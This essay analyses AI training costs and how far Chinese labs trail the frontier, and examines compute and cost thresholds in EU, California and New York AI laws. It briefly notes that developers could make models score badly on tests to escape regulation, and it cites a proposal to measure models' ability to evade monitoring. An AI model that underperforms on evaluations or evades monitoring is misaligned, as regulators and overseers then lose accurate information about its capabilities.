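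Extending a shrinking gap in a straight line is a poor way to forecast when it will close. Dborin's *Prediction* used the time open-weight models had taken to catch up to predict that one would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day the best was 93 days behind. An open-weight model had come very close six weeks earlier, when Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in October with a score of 55 on another Artificial Analysis measure, the Intelligence Index. That put it ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

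### Kimi K2 Thinking's $4.6 million

Moonshot released the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CNBC, citing one unnamed person, reported that the model had cost $4.6 million to train. When Reddit users asked about the figure a few days later, Moonshot's team replied that it was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify because much of it went to research and experiments.

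Moonshot built K2 Thinking from Kimi K2, a July 2025 model with 32 billion active parameters, pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the six-FLOP rule, that pre-training took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. It would have cost $4.8 million at the price per FLOP that DeepSeek paid for V3, which is close to the reported figure. But Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP for K2 Thinking, and the other 1.2 × 10^24 presumably went to post-training. Post-training alone would cost about $4.5 million on H800s at $2 an hour and 15% utilisation.

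The $4.6 million could therefore be the cost of the pre-training or of the reinforcement learning that followed, but it is unlikely to cover both. Together they would cost about $9 million, not counting experiments, staff or data.

The model also trailed the leading models. CAISI (2025) called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing in real software, it solved 56% of the tasks, against 63% for GPT-5 and 67% for Anthropic's older Opus 4.

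Moonshot's next generation must have cost much more. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2, though the cost depends on how many are active for each token. If K3 uses the same 3% as K2 and was trained on twice as much text, its pre-training would take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or $43 million at 30% utilisation and the autumn 2026 price of $2.75 per GPU-hour. *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) gives a range of active shares for some Chinese models that goes up to 10%, and at that share K3's pre-training would cost about $134 million. Both figures are guesses, but even the lower one is more than five times what K2's pre-training would cost at the same price.

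A price for the newest training stage of Kimi K3.1 Pro would mislead as R1's $294,000 did, because it would leave out the cost of the base model. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 in the same way (SiliconANGLE, *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades*, 2026).

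### A tenth of the cost

In July 2026 Li reported an estimate by the bank UBS that leading Chinese models cost roughly a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones. Li's article does not break down the costs for either group. It attributes the difference to smaller models, fewer active parameters and better use of chips. But its figures for chip use, over 70% at leading Chinese providers against 40–50% in the industry, seem to describe serving customers, which does not affect training cost.

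Epoch AI's FLOP estimates let us compare final training runs. Each row below pairs a Chinese model with an American model that has a similar score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Chinese model | FLOP | American model | FLOP | American ÷ Chinese | Chinese model came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 4.4 × 10^24 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | 1.1 | 2 months later |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 4.0 × 10^24 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | 8 | 3 months later |
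| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 11 | 6 months later |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 86 | 7 months later |

The ratio is roughly a tenth in the two middle rows. In the other rows, it depends heavily on which American model is chosen, and Epoch AI labels its counts for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, took about as much computation as the Chinese models it competed with, so the saving isn't unique to Chinese labs. Labs seem to achieve it when they build a compact model some months after someone else has reached the same level.

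Kimi K2.5 came out six months after GPT-5, which explains part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that better training techniques and data make a given model about three times cheaper to develop each year. Over six months, that would cut the cost by a factor of 1.7 and leave a ratio of about seven to explain. Distillation may explain another part. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another House committee's chairman, says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The Chinese cost figure would not include what it cost to develop those capabilities.

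A ratio of research compute instead of final training runs would compare companies rather than models. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai's research compute ran at about a tenth of Anthropic's rate for that year, and MiniMax's at about a twentieth. Both had weaker models than Anthropic, so these figures don't show what it would cost to build a model as good as Anthropic's.

### DeepSeek's $12 billion

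In November 2026, DeepSeek closed a funding round backed by Tencent. In October, while DeepSeek was still raising the money, reports put the total between $12 billion and $15 billion (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). Even $12 billion is more than 2,000 times the cost of V3's final training run.

Yet the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that "we simply can't afford to train the largest models" (Stan 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). His statement is consistent with the size of the round once the cost of experiments is included. A run of Grok 4's size, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would cost about $1.3 billion at autumn 2026 compute rental prices. If DeepSeek spent as much on other research compute per dollar of training as OpenAI did in 2024, one such model would cost about $13 billion, most or all of the round. At MiniMax's lower ratio, it would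 cost nearly $6 billion.

DeepSeek's funding round is also unusually large for China. It roughly equals all private investment in AI there in 2025, which came to $12.4 billion, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. Global Neighbours reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, about ten times as much as DeepSeek's round.

The research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, and more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027, according to Stan's summary of its September findings. Even so, the Chinese build-out is only 15–20% of the American one. Chinese AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, which is less than 8% of the spending planned for 2026 and less than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone.

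Most of the $139 billion buys data centres that also serve customers, run other companies' software and last for years, so the total is not the cost of training. But it includes the chips on which Chinese developers train. Their own revenue covers very little of this spending, so they depend on parent companies and investors being willing to keep paying. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which back several of the leading laboratories, now spend more cash than they take in.

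### Chips that are not for sale

American export controls keep Chinese developers from buying some chips at any price. Nvidia needs a licence to sell them its best chips, and the US later restricted the weaker models Nvidia designed for China.

Chinese companies used to be able to get round the controls by renting chips abroad. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could legally buy Nvidia's newest hardware and let a Chinese company train on it remotely. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Stan reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned that week that the new curbs would slow their growth in AI.

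Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). By the formula for average lag, with a lag of two months at each release and six months between releases, Moonshot would be about five months behind. With a year between releases, it would be eight months behind on average and fourteen at worst, even if every new model came as close to the frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a similar figure, a lag of up to nine months.

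Chinese companies can also use domestic chips. Their newest models have more than a trillion parameters and are adapted to these chips, according to a brokerage report cited by Chang (2026) in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*. Moving a training run to different hardware takes engineering time, and a rental price in dollars does not reflect how many domestic chips a developer can get.

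Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, disagrees with those who put chips first. He told The New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" in the long run. There is good evidence for his view. Chinese developers found ways to use Nvidia's chips for most of the period in which they fell behind, and Liang's remark is about money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly argues that the long-run gap between open and closed models is more a matter of economics than of ability.

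But money and chips are hard to separate. Li names computing capacity as the main constraint on Chinese providers, because they can't earn revenue from customers they lack the chips to serve. A chip shortage would then show up in Rhodium's figures as weak revenue, which would discourage investors. Export controls also reduce how much computing each dollar buys, so a budget that looks sufficient at US rental prices for chips may not be.

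DeepSeek's next large model should help distinguish between the two explanations. The company has the money for one very big attempt, which it must make under the November rule. If the model is still half a year or more behind, a shortage of capital will be a less convincing explanation than it was for V4.

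## Laws triggered by the compute or cost of one run

Some recent laws that regulate AI developers use the compute or cost of a training run to decide which models they cover. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in the California and New York laws. An earlier California bill and the first version of New York's law also set a cost threshold of $100 million. Legislators use these thresholds as a proxy for a model's capability, which they cannot measure in advance.

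### What each law counts

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

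The Act gives little detail on which computation counts toward a model's total. In its non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission tells developers to include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, unless the data is public. A developer that generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. By the same logic, the computation used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning should count too.

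The guidelines exclude computation that helped only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research and failed experiments. They also exclude safety tests and the training of a teacher model used in distillation. All operations count equally, including cheaper 8-bit ones like V3's.

This makes the EU total close to the compute used for the final training run and for generating private synthetic data. Experiments used most of the research compute at every company whose accounts allow an estimate, and almost none of that compute counts toward the total. Excluding it also lowers the total for developers with the best research, because experiments that make training more efficient reduce the FLOP needed to train the next model.

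*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model must publish a short report when it releases one and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliated companies, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

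New York's RAISE Act now has the same definitions. The legislature first passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), then replaced it with *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). The amendment removes the cost and distillation tests, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

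Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047, 2024).

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as first passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Money test | None | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | Run over $100 million | Run over $100 million, and the developer's frontier runs over $100 million in total |
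| Experiment runs | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded from the cost |
| Synthetic data | Counted unless public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Post-training | Counted | Counted | Separate test for fine-tuning a covered model | Not mentioned |
| Teacher's training | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not added, but a separate test covers students of a frontier model |
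| Base model's training | Counted, with a separate rule for outside modifiers | Unclear when someone else trained it | Matters only if the base is a covered model | Not mentioned |

### The $100 million price

SB 1047 priced a run's computing at average cloud rates on the day training began. The first version of New York's law defined compute cost more specifically, as the cost of computing for "the final training run" at published American cloud prices. DeepSeek gave the same kind of rental-equivalent cost for V3.

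The price test would have made little difference at first. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million chip-hours on H100s at 30% utilisation, so it costs less than $100 million only if a chip-hour costs less than $1.07. But chips have delivered about 38% more computing per dollar each year. If that trend resumed from autumn 2026 prices, a 10^26 FLOP run would cost less than $100 million in about three years. After that, the price test would determine which models the law covered, and the compute of the largest exempt run would grow by 38% a year.

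The cost also depends on which rate the developer uses, because advertised rates are higher than what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, the same run would have cost about $330 million at the median advertised rate and $257 million at the rate in completed rentals.

The first version of New York's law applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. Its definition of compute cost again included only final runs, so the total would have excluded the roughly $4.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on other research compute in 2024.

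### Three models put through the rules

Grok 4 is a simple case because its training used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every compute threshold, and its chip time would cost several hundred million dollars at any plausible price.

The distilled model s1 crosses none of these thresholds. Its 26-minute final run used at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Under the EU guidelines, its developers would add the compute used to train the Qwen model they started from, bringing the total to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP on the assumptions used earlier for Alibaba's run. They would not add the compute used to train Google's Gemini, which wrote the worked answers. The first version of New York's law covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the distilled model's own final run cost more than $5 million. The final run for s1 cost $19. Training a network of V3's size on the 13 million Claude exchanges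 that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax would cost about $52,000. A $5 million threshold would therefore cover distilled models trained almost from scratch and miss the cheap ones that make distillation a concern.

The rule also applied only if the teacher was itself a frontier model, which most Claude models released in 2026 would not be, and the student was smaller than the teacher.

The EU guidelines are harder to apply when a developer distils its own model. They exclude the teacher's training from the student's total, but they treat everything a developer does after its large pre-training run as work on the same model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's blog post, concluded that a small variant of a large model still counts as general-purpose if the large one did. If the same reasoning holds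 for systemic risk, a developer could not avoid the duties by releasing only the small version, but an outside company that distilled the same model could avoid them.

The Commission treats a company that modifies another's model as the provider of a new model if the modification took more than a third of the original's training compute. If another company, rather than DeepSeek, had made R1 from V3's published weights, the threshold would have been about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the roughly 3.3 × 10^24 used to train V3. The work on R1 used 147,000 chip-hours, which could have supplied at most about 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP with every chip running at its full 8-bit speed. The company would therefore have had no duties as a provider, although this kind of training made the precursor model far better at mathematics. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the one-third test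 at present and calls it forward-looking.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a base model with systemic risk, a third is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $9 million of chip time at autumn 2026 prices and pre-training utilisation.

R1 would also fall outside the American rules, since V3 and R1 together used far less than 10^26 operations. Those rules are less clear about someone who fine-tunes another developer's open weights when the original training used more than 10^26. SB 53 counts the original run, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that whoever does the fine-tuning counts only their own. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law,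 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). SB 1047 explicitly covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million, and it required the original developer to take reasonable care over the risks of lesser modifications.

### Strong models below the line

The 10^26 threshold was meant to capture frontier models, but in 2026 some of them were below it. Most of that year's Claude models were also below it, many far below, according to a post by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25. Anthropic may well be a frontier developer under SB 53 because of its largest models, but it doesn't have to publish release reports for models below the threshold, however capable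 they are.

The EU's lower threshold covers more of these models, including GPT-5 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. But Kimi K2.5, which came out six months after GPT-5 and scored about as well, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and falls below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of developing a given capability falls threefold each year. If that fall comes entirely from using less computation, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two years.

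A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because the largest budgets keep growing. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected the total compute used for training and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more new ones each year than the year before. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run so far would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

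Developments since then make the 10^26 forecast look high. It assumes that developers will keep increasing the compute used in their largest runs, but OpenAI used less to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, Anthropic advanced the frontier with runs below 10^26, and the largest run on Epoch AI's list is still Grok 4, from July 2025. The forecast has two more years to come true, and there may be large undisclosed runs. The leading developers rarely publish FLOP counts, so any tally of models above either threshold depends on outside estimates.

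These estimates can be wrong by enough to change whether a law appears to cover a model. SB 53 would cover the Claude Opus 4 models under Vladimir Nesov's first estimate of their size, but not under his estimate after Anthropic's disclosure.

### The case for a filter

Governor Newsom of California objected to more than the price test in SB 1047. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove equally dangerous. A year later California enacted SB 53, which dropped the price test but kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. The legislature acknowledged in the law's text that models behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law.

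A compute threshold is worth keeping because regulators have to decide which developers must do safety work before a model is finished, when there are no test scores. Developers already know roughly how much computing they will use, because they have to reserve the chips. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10^25 operations. It accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. It calls training compute an imperfect proxy, but one that combines a model's size and its amount of training data in a single number that developers can work out fairly easily.

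The EU threshold is also only a presumption. A developer can argue that a model above it is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission could therefore, in principle, designate Kimi K2.5. It can also change the threshold itself. California has a weaker safeguard. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the legislature would have to pass them.

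A regulator needs a list of developers to supervise, and a test that is easy to apply and finds most of them is useful even if it misses some. These texts were not meant to forecast who can afford a frontier model, and on the evidence of 2026, using the list to count everyone with the capability would give too low a number.

The argument that developers know a model's training compute early has also become weaker. A developer can plan pre-training months ahead, but it can keep adding reinforcement learning to a finished model for as long as that helps, as Moonshot did to make Kimi K3.1 Pro. To deal with this, the Commission says developers must keep a running total of compute throughout the model's life and notify it whenever the total crosses the threshold.

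### Tests on the developer

A legislature could also base its threshold on a company's spending or revenue. SB 53 does this in part with its revenue test, which fits the law's stated aim of sparing smaller companies. But revenue is a weak guide to capability. MiniMax and Z.ai had revenue far below the $500 million threshold in 2025, yet both were training models some months behind the leaders'. DeepSeek could raise 100 billion yuan from investors and still stay under a revenue threshold for years.

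Total research compute would be a better measure of effort. A threshold of $100 million a year in research compute would have covered MiniMax, which spent $142 million in those nine months, and Z.ai, which spent $183 million in six months. MiniMax's final runs probably each cost less than $100 million, since together they cost about $40 million over a year. A developer also couldn't get below such a threshold by moving work from the final run to experiments.

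But a spending test identifies a company, not a model, so the regulator would still have to decide which of the company's models need attention. The test also depends on how companies keep their books, which explains part of the rise in Z.ai's computing fees in 2025, and a privately owned developer such as DeepSeek publishes no accounts. Someone who fine-tuned a strong open-weight model for a few thousand dollars would escape this test as easily as the others.

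### Tests on the model

Capability tests measure what the laws are about, and the AI Act already allows for them. The Commission may add benchmarks to its criteria, and a developer contesting the presumption is expected to submit test results or forecasts of them. But it is hard to agree on which tests to use. DeepSeek V4 was two months behind the leading American models on tests chosen by DeepSeek, and eight months behind on tests chosen by CAISI. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation would also have a reason to make its model score badly.

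In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure between compute and capability. He published OpenAI's record of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training and before reinforcement learning:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text and p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The expression inside the brackets is the pre-training loss, so each measure can be calculated from the other.

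*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes perplexity as the shared metric for limits across the industry. Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

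Unlike a FLOP threshold, a perplexity threshold reflects better algorithms. A developer that trains twice as efficiently gets a lower loss, and therefore a lower perplexity, from the same computation, but its FLOP count doesn't change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from the evaluation group METR who preferred perplexity to compute for this reason, though he was unsure that it was the right metric.

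Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December with his company's loss curve and three objections. He argued that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, that developers can shift the number by changing the training mix or the test format, and that a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The figures support the first objection. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists several models from Kaplan's article with their scores on a capability index:

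| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | as above | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | as above | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any other OpenAI model in the table but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Such a limit also would not distinguish V3 from R1, which have the same pre-training loss because they were built from the same pre-trained network.

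A FLOP count that includes post-training captures at least some of that work, so perplexity would work better alongside the compute threshold than in place of it. Kaplan proposes combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He offered to share data with OpenAI and others.

A law based on loss would also need a common test, which neither company has supplied. Each company computes loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but can't tell which company's model is ahead. Under SB 53, California's reviewers should favour definitions that outsiders can verify, and loss does not meet that standard yet.

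## Estimating what a follower must spend

The gap between the figure for a training run and the full cost behind it varies enormously from case to case.

| Case | Figure for the run | What it counts | Fuller figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $40 million | Final run, amortised | $140–190 million, development with staff | about 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million | Final run at rental prices | $7–22 million with experiments; $125 million to buy the cluster | 1.2–4; 22 |
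| DeepSeek-R1 | $294,000 | Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | $5.9 million with V3's run | 20 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $480 million | Final runs of released models | $5 billion, all research compute | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A few tens of millions | One model's training | $3.7–4.4 billion, Anthropic's research compute for 2025 | about 100 |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $40 million | Final runs | $180 million, all research compute | 4.4 |
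| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $27 million | Final runs | $216 million, all research compute | 8 |
| OPT-175B | $2 million | 33 days of useful computing | $5.5 million for three months of the cluster | 2.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | $4.6 million | Unclear, probably one of two stages | $9 million for both stages | 2 |
| s1 | $19 | A 26-minute run | $7 million with the base model | about 380,000 |

No single multiplier will turn a run's price into a budget, because the fuller figures count different things. A forecaster can instead add up what a follower has to pay for:

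follower's cost = R × (1 + s × e) + staff + data and access + minimum hardware commitment

R is the price of the follower's own final run, e is the money spent on experiments per dollar of final run, and s is the share of those experiments the follower must repeat. The hardware commitment is the cost of chips the follower must pay for but does not use.

### How much cheaper the run gets

The follower's run costs less than the leader's because methods and data improve in the meantime. If the leader paid L, the lag is t years and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then

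R = L ÷ g^t

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that g is about 6. They first placed 179 AI models on one scale of capability by combining scores from 38 sets of tests. They then related each model's capability C to its training computation F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra computation, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because models within a generation differ in size but share the same methods. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or 5.9.

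The estimate depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues put the whole range at 1 to 50 and could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

Other estimates fall both above and below theirs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found a threefold gain in 2024, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64, according to Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The essay's own best guess is tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5. Sixfold is a fair central value, with 3 and 10 as reasonable low and high values.

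### Why a follower may gain less

All these estimates describe the whole field or its leading models, and there are several reasons to think a follower gets less.

The first is that developers do not all have the same methods. The essay acknowledges that an earlier paper by the same author assumed they did. Parker Whitfill, who has published a rival estimate, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

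The formula can allow for this. If the follower's methods are as good as the leader's were m years earlier, the follower gains from only t − m years of progress. With a lag of a year and methods six months behind, the run gets 2.4 times cheaper instead of 6 times, and matching a $200 million run costs $82 million. With the same lag, a follower whose methods are a full year behind saves nothing.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates innovations that help mainly when a lot of computing is used from those that help at any scale. In one experiment that the Epoch AI essay describes, the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design in small runs and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. A follower that trains at a smaller scale would then get less of the benefit. DeepSeek's most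 useful innovations also worked best at scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. This objection applies most to small laboratories, while V3's run was large enough to benefit from such methods.

Better data may account for more of the measured progress than better algorithms. GPT-2 and V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency had improved tenfold a year, V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. According to the essay, changes in network design probably can't explain a gain that large, and cleaner and synthetic data probably explain much of it. But OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, and the data supplier Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion. If the follower has to buy equally good data, that expense cancels part of the saving in R. Where someone has already published good data,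 as Nvidia did with the text that sped up Karpathy's nanochat, the follower keeps the saving.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower match broad capabilities with several times less computing. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's recipe, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound on its savings.

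### Hardware prices

Cheaper chips should lower R further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a rate of about 1.3 times more computing per dollar each year. The price performance of Nvidia-type chips doubled roughly every two years between 2006 and 2021, or about 1.4 times a year. At 1.38 times a year, the rate used to calculate GPT-4's amortised costs, a $200 million run would cost $24 million a year later instead of $33 million.

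That trend failed in 2026, when chip rents rose. A run that cost $33 million in chip rent in October 2025 would have cost roughly $54 million a year later. It is safer to leave hardware trends out of the central estimate and price the run at the prevailing rent.

### Experiments

If all research compute outside final runs counts as experiments, Denain and Wu's estimates put e at 9.4 for OpenAI, 7.1 for Z.ai and 3.4 for MiniMax.

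MiniMax and Z.ai are followers, so their ratios already reflect any experiments they skipped. A forecaster who starts from MiniMax's 3.4 should therefore set s at 1 to avoid counting the same saving twice. Values of s below 1 make sense only with a leader's ratio. Relative to OpenAI's 9.4, MiniMax repeated about 36% of the experiments per dollar of final run, and Z.ai about 76%.

Teams that copied a documented model used only 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computing in total as in their final runs. Compared with OpenAI's ratio, this puts s between 0.05 and 0.18. None of these teams copied a model as recent or as secret as today's frontier models, so 0.1 is an optimistic value for a follower now.

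The formula also scales experiments to the follower's cheaper run. That is right if the follower tests its ideas with current methods, but a follower that had to rediscover something the leader kept secret could need larger tests.

### A $200 million run, one and two years later

Suppose a leader's final training run cost $200 million. If the cost of matching it falls sixfold each year, a follower's run costs $33 million after one year and $5.6 million after two. The follower must also pay for experiments, which raise its total spending to a multiple of those figures.

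| Experiments the follower needs | 1 + s × e | Research compute, one-year lag | Research compute, two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0) | 1 | $33 million | $5.6 million |
| A tenth of OpenAI's (s = 0.1, e = 9.4) | 1.9 | $65 million | $11 million |
| As MiniMax (s = 1, e = 3.4) | 4.4 | $150 million | $25 million |
| As Z.ai (s = 1, e = 7.1) | 8.1 | $270 million | $45 million |
| As OpenAI (s = 1, e = 9.4) | 10.4 | $350 million | $58 million |

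A follower must also pay staff. MiniMax spent about 35 cents on all its staff for every dollar of research compute in 2025, and Z.ai spent 39 cents. A small team that sticks to a published recipe needs less, perhaps as little as the $10 million a year that Nathan Lambert gave as a minimum for DeepSeek.

There is little evidence on data spending. Computing and staff made up about 98% of MiniMax's research spending, which leaves roughly $5 million a year for everything else. This probably understates what its data was worth, because the cost of producing synthetic data is counted as computing. Collecting 13 million answers from Claude, as Anthropic accuses MiniMax of doing, would have cost at most about $9 million at public prices.

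A cheap run can require an expensive hardware commitment. At $2.75 per chip-hour, a $33 million run needs about 12 million chip-hours, or 5,600 H100s for 90 days. A cloud company may insist on a one-year contract for a cluster of that size, which would cost $135 million. A follower with enough experiments to use all of that capacity would pay nothing extra, but one that skipped the experiments would pay for idle chips unless it could sublet them. Buying the cluster would cost about $340 million at the prices assumed for V3's hardware, though the owner could sell it afterwards.

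The table adds everything up for a one-year lag, in millions of dollars.

| | Copier renting by the hour | Copier on a one-year contract | Like MiniMax | Like Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Experiments | 31 | 31 | 114 | 238 |
| Staff | 10 | 10 | 52 | 107 |
| Data and access | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unused chips | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | about 80 | about 150 | about 205 | about 380 |

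A follower that spent the way MiniMax does would therefore need about $200 million to match the model a year later. This is close to the leader's headline figure only by coincidence, and the leader also spent far more than that. A forecaster who applied the sixfold gain alone and concluded that $33 million would be enough would underestimate the cost by a factor of two to eleven.

The efficiency gain, g, matters most. Across the 2-to-50 range in the Epoch AI essay, the final run costs from $4 million to $100 million after one year. After two years, the highest cost is 625 times the lowest, because the uncertainty compounds each year. Changing s from 0 to 1 at OpenAI's ratio changes research compute by a factor of about 10, whatever the lag. If g is between 3 and 10, the experiments matter at least as much as the efficiency gain for lags of a year or less. In that case, it is most useful to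 find out how much a follower has to work out for itself.

### Whether staff can replace computing

The formula adds staff and research compute as if they were separate purchases, but a laboratory needs both to make progress. Researchers think of ideas and write the code for testing them, and chips run the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

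software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

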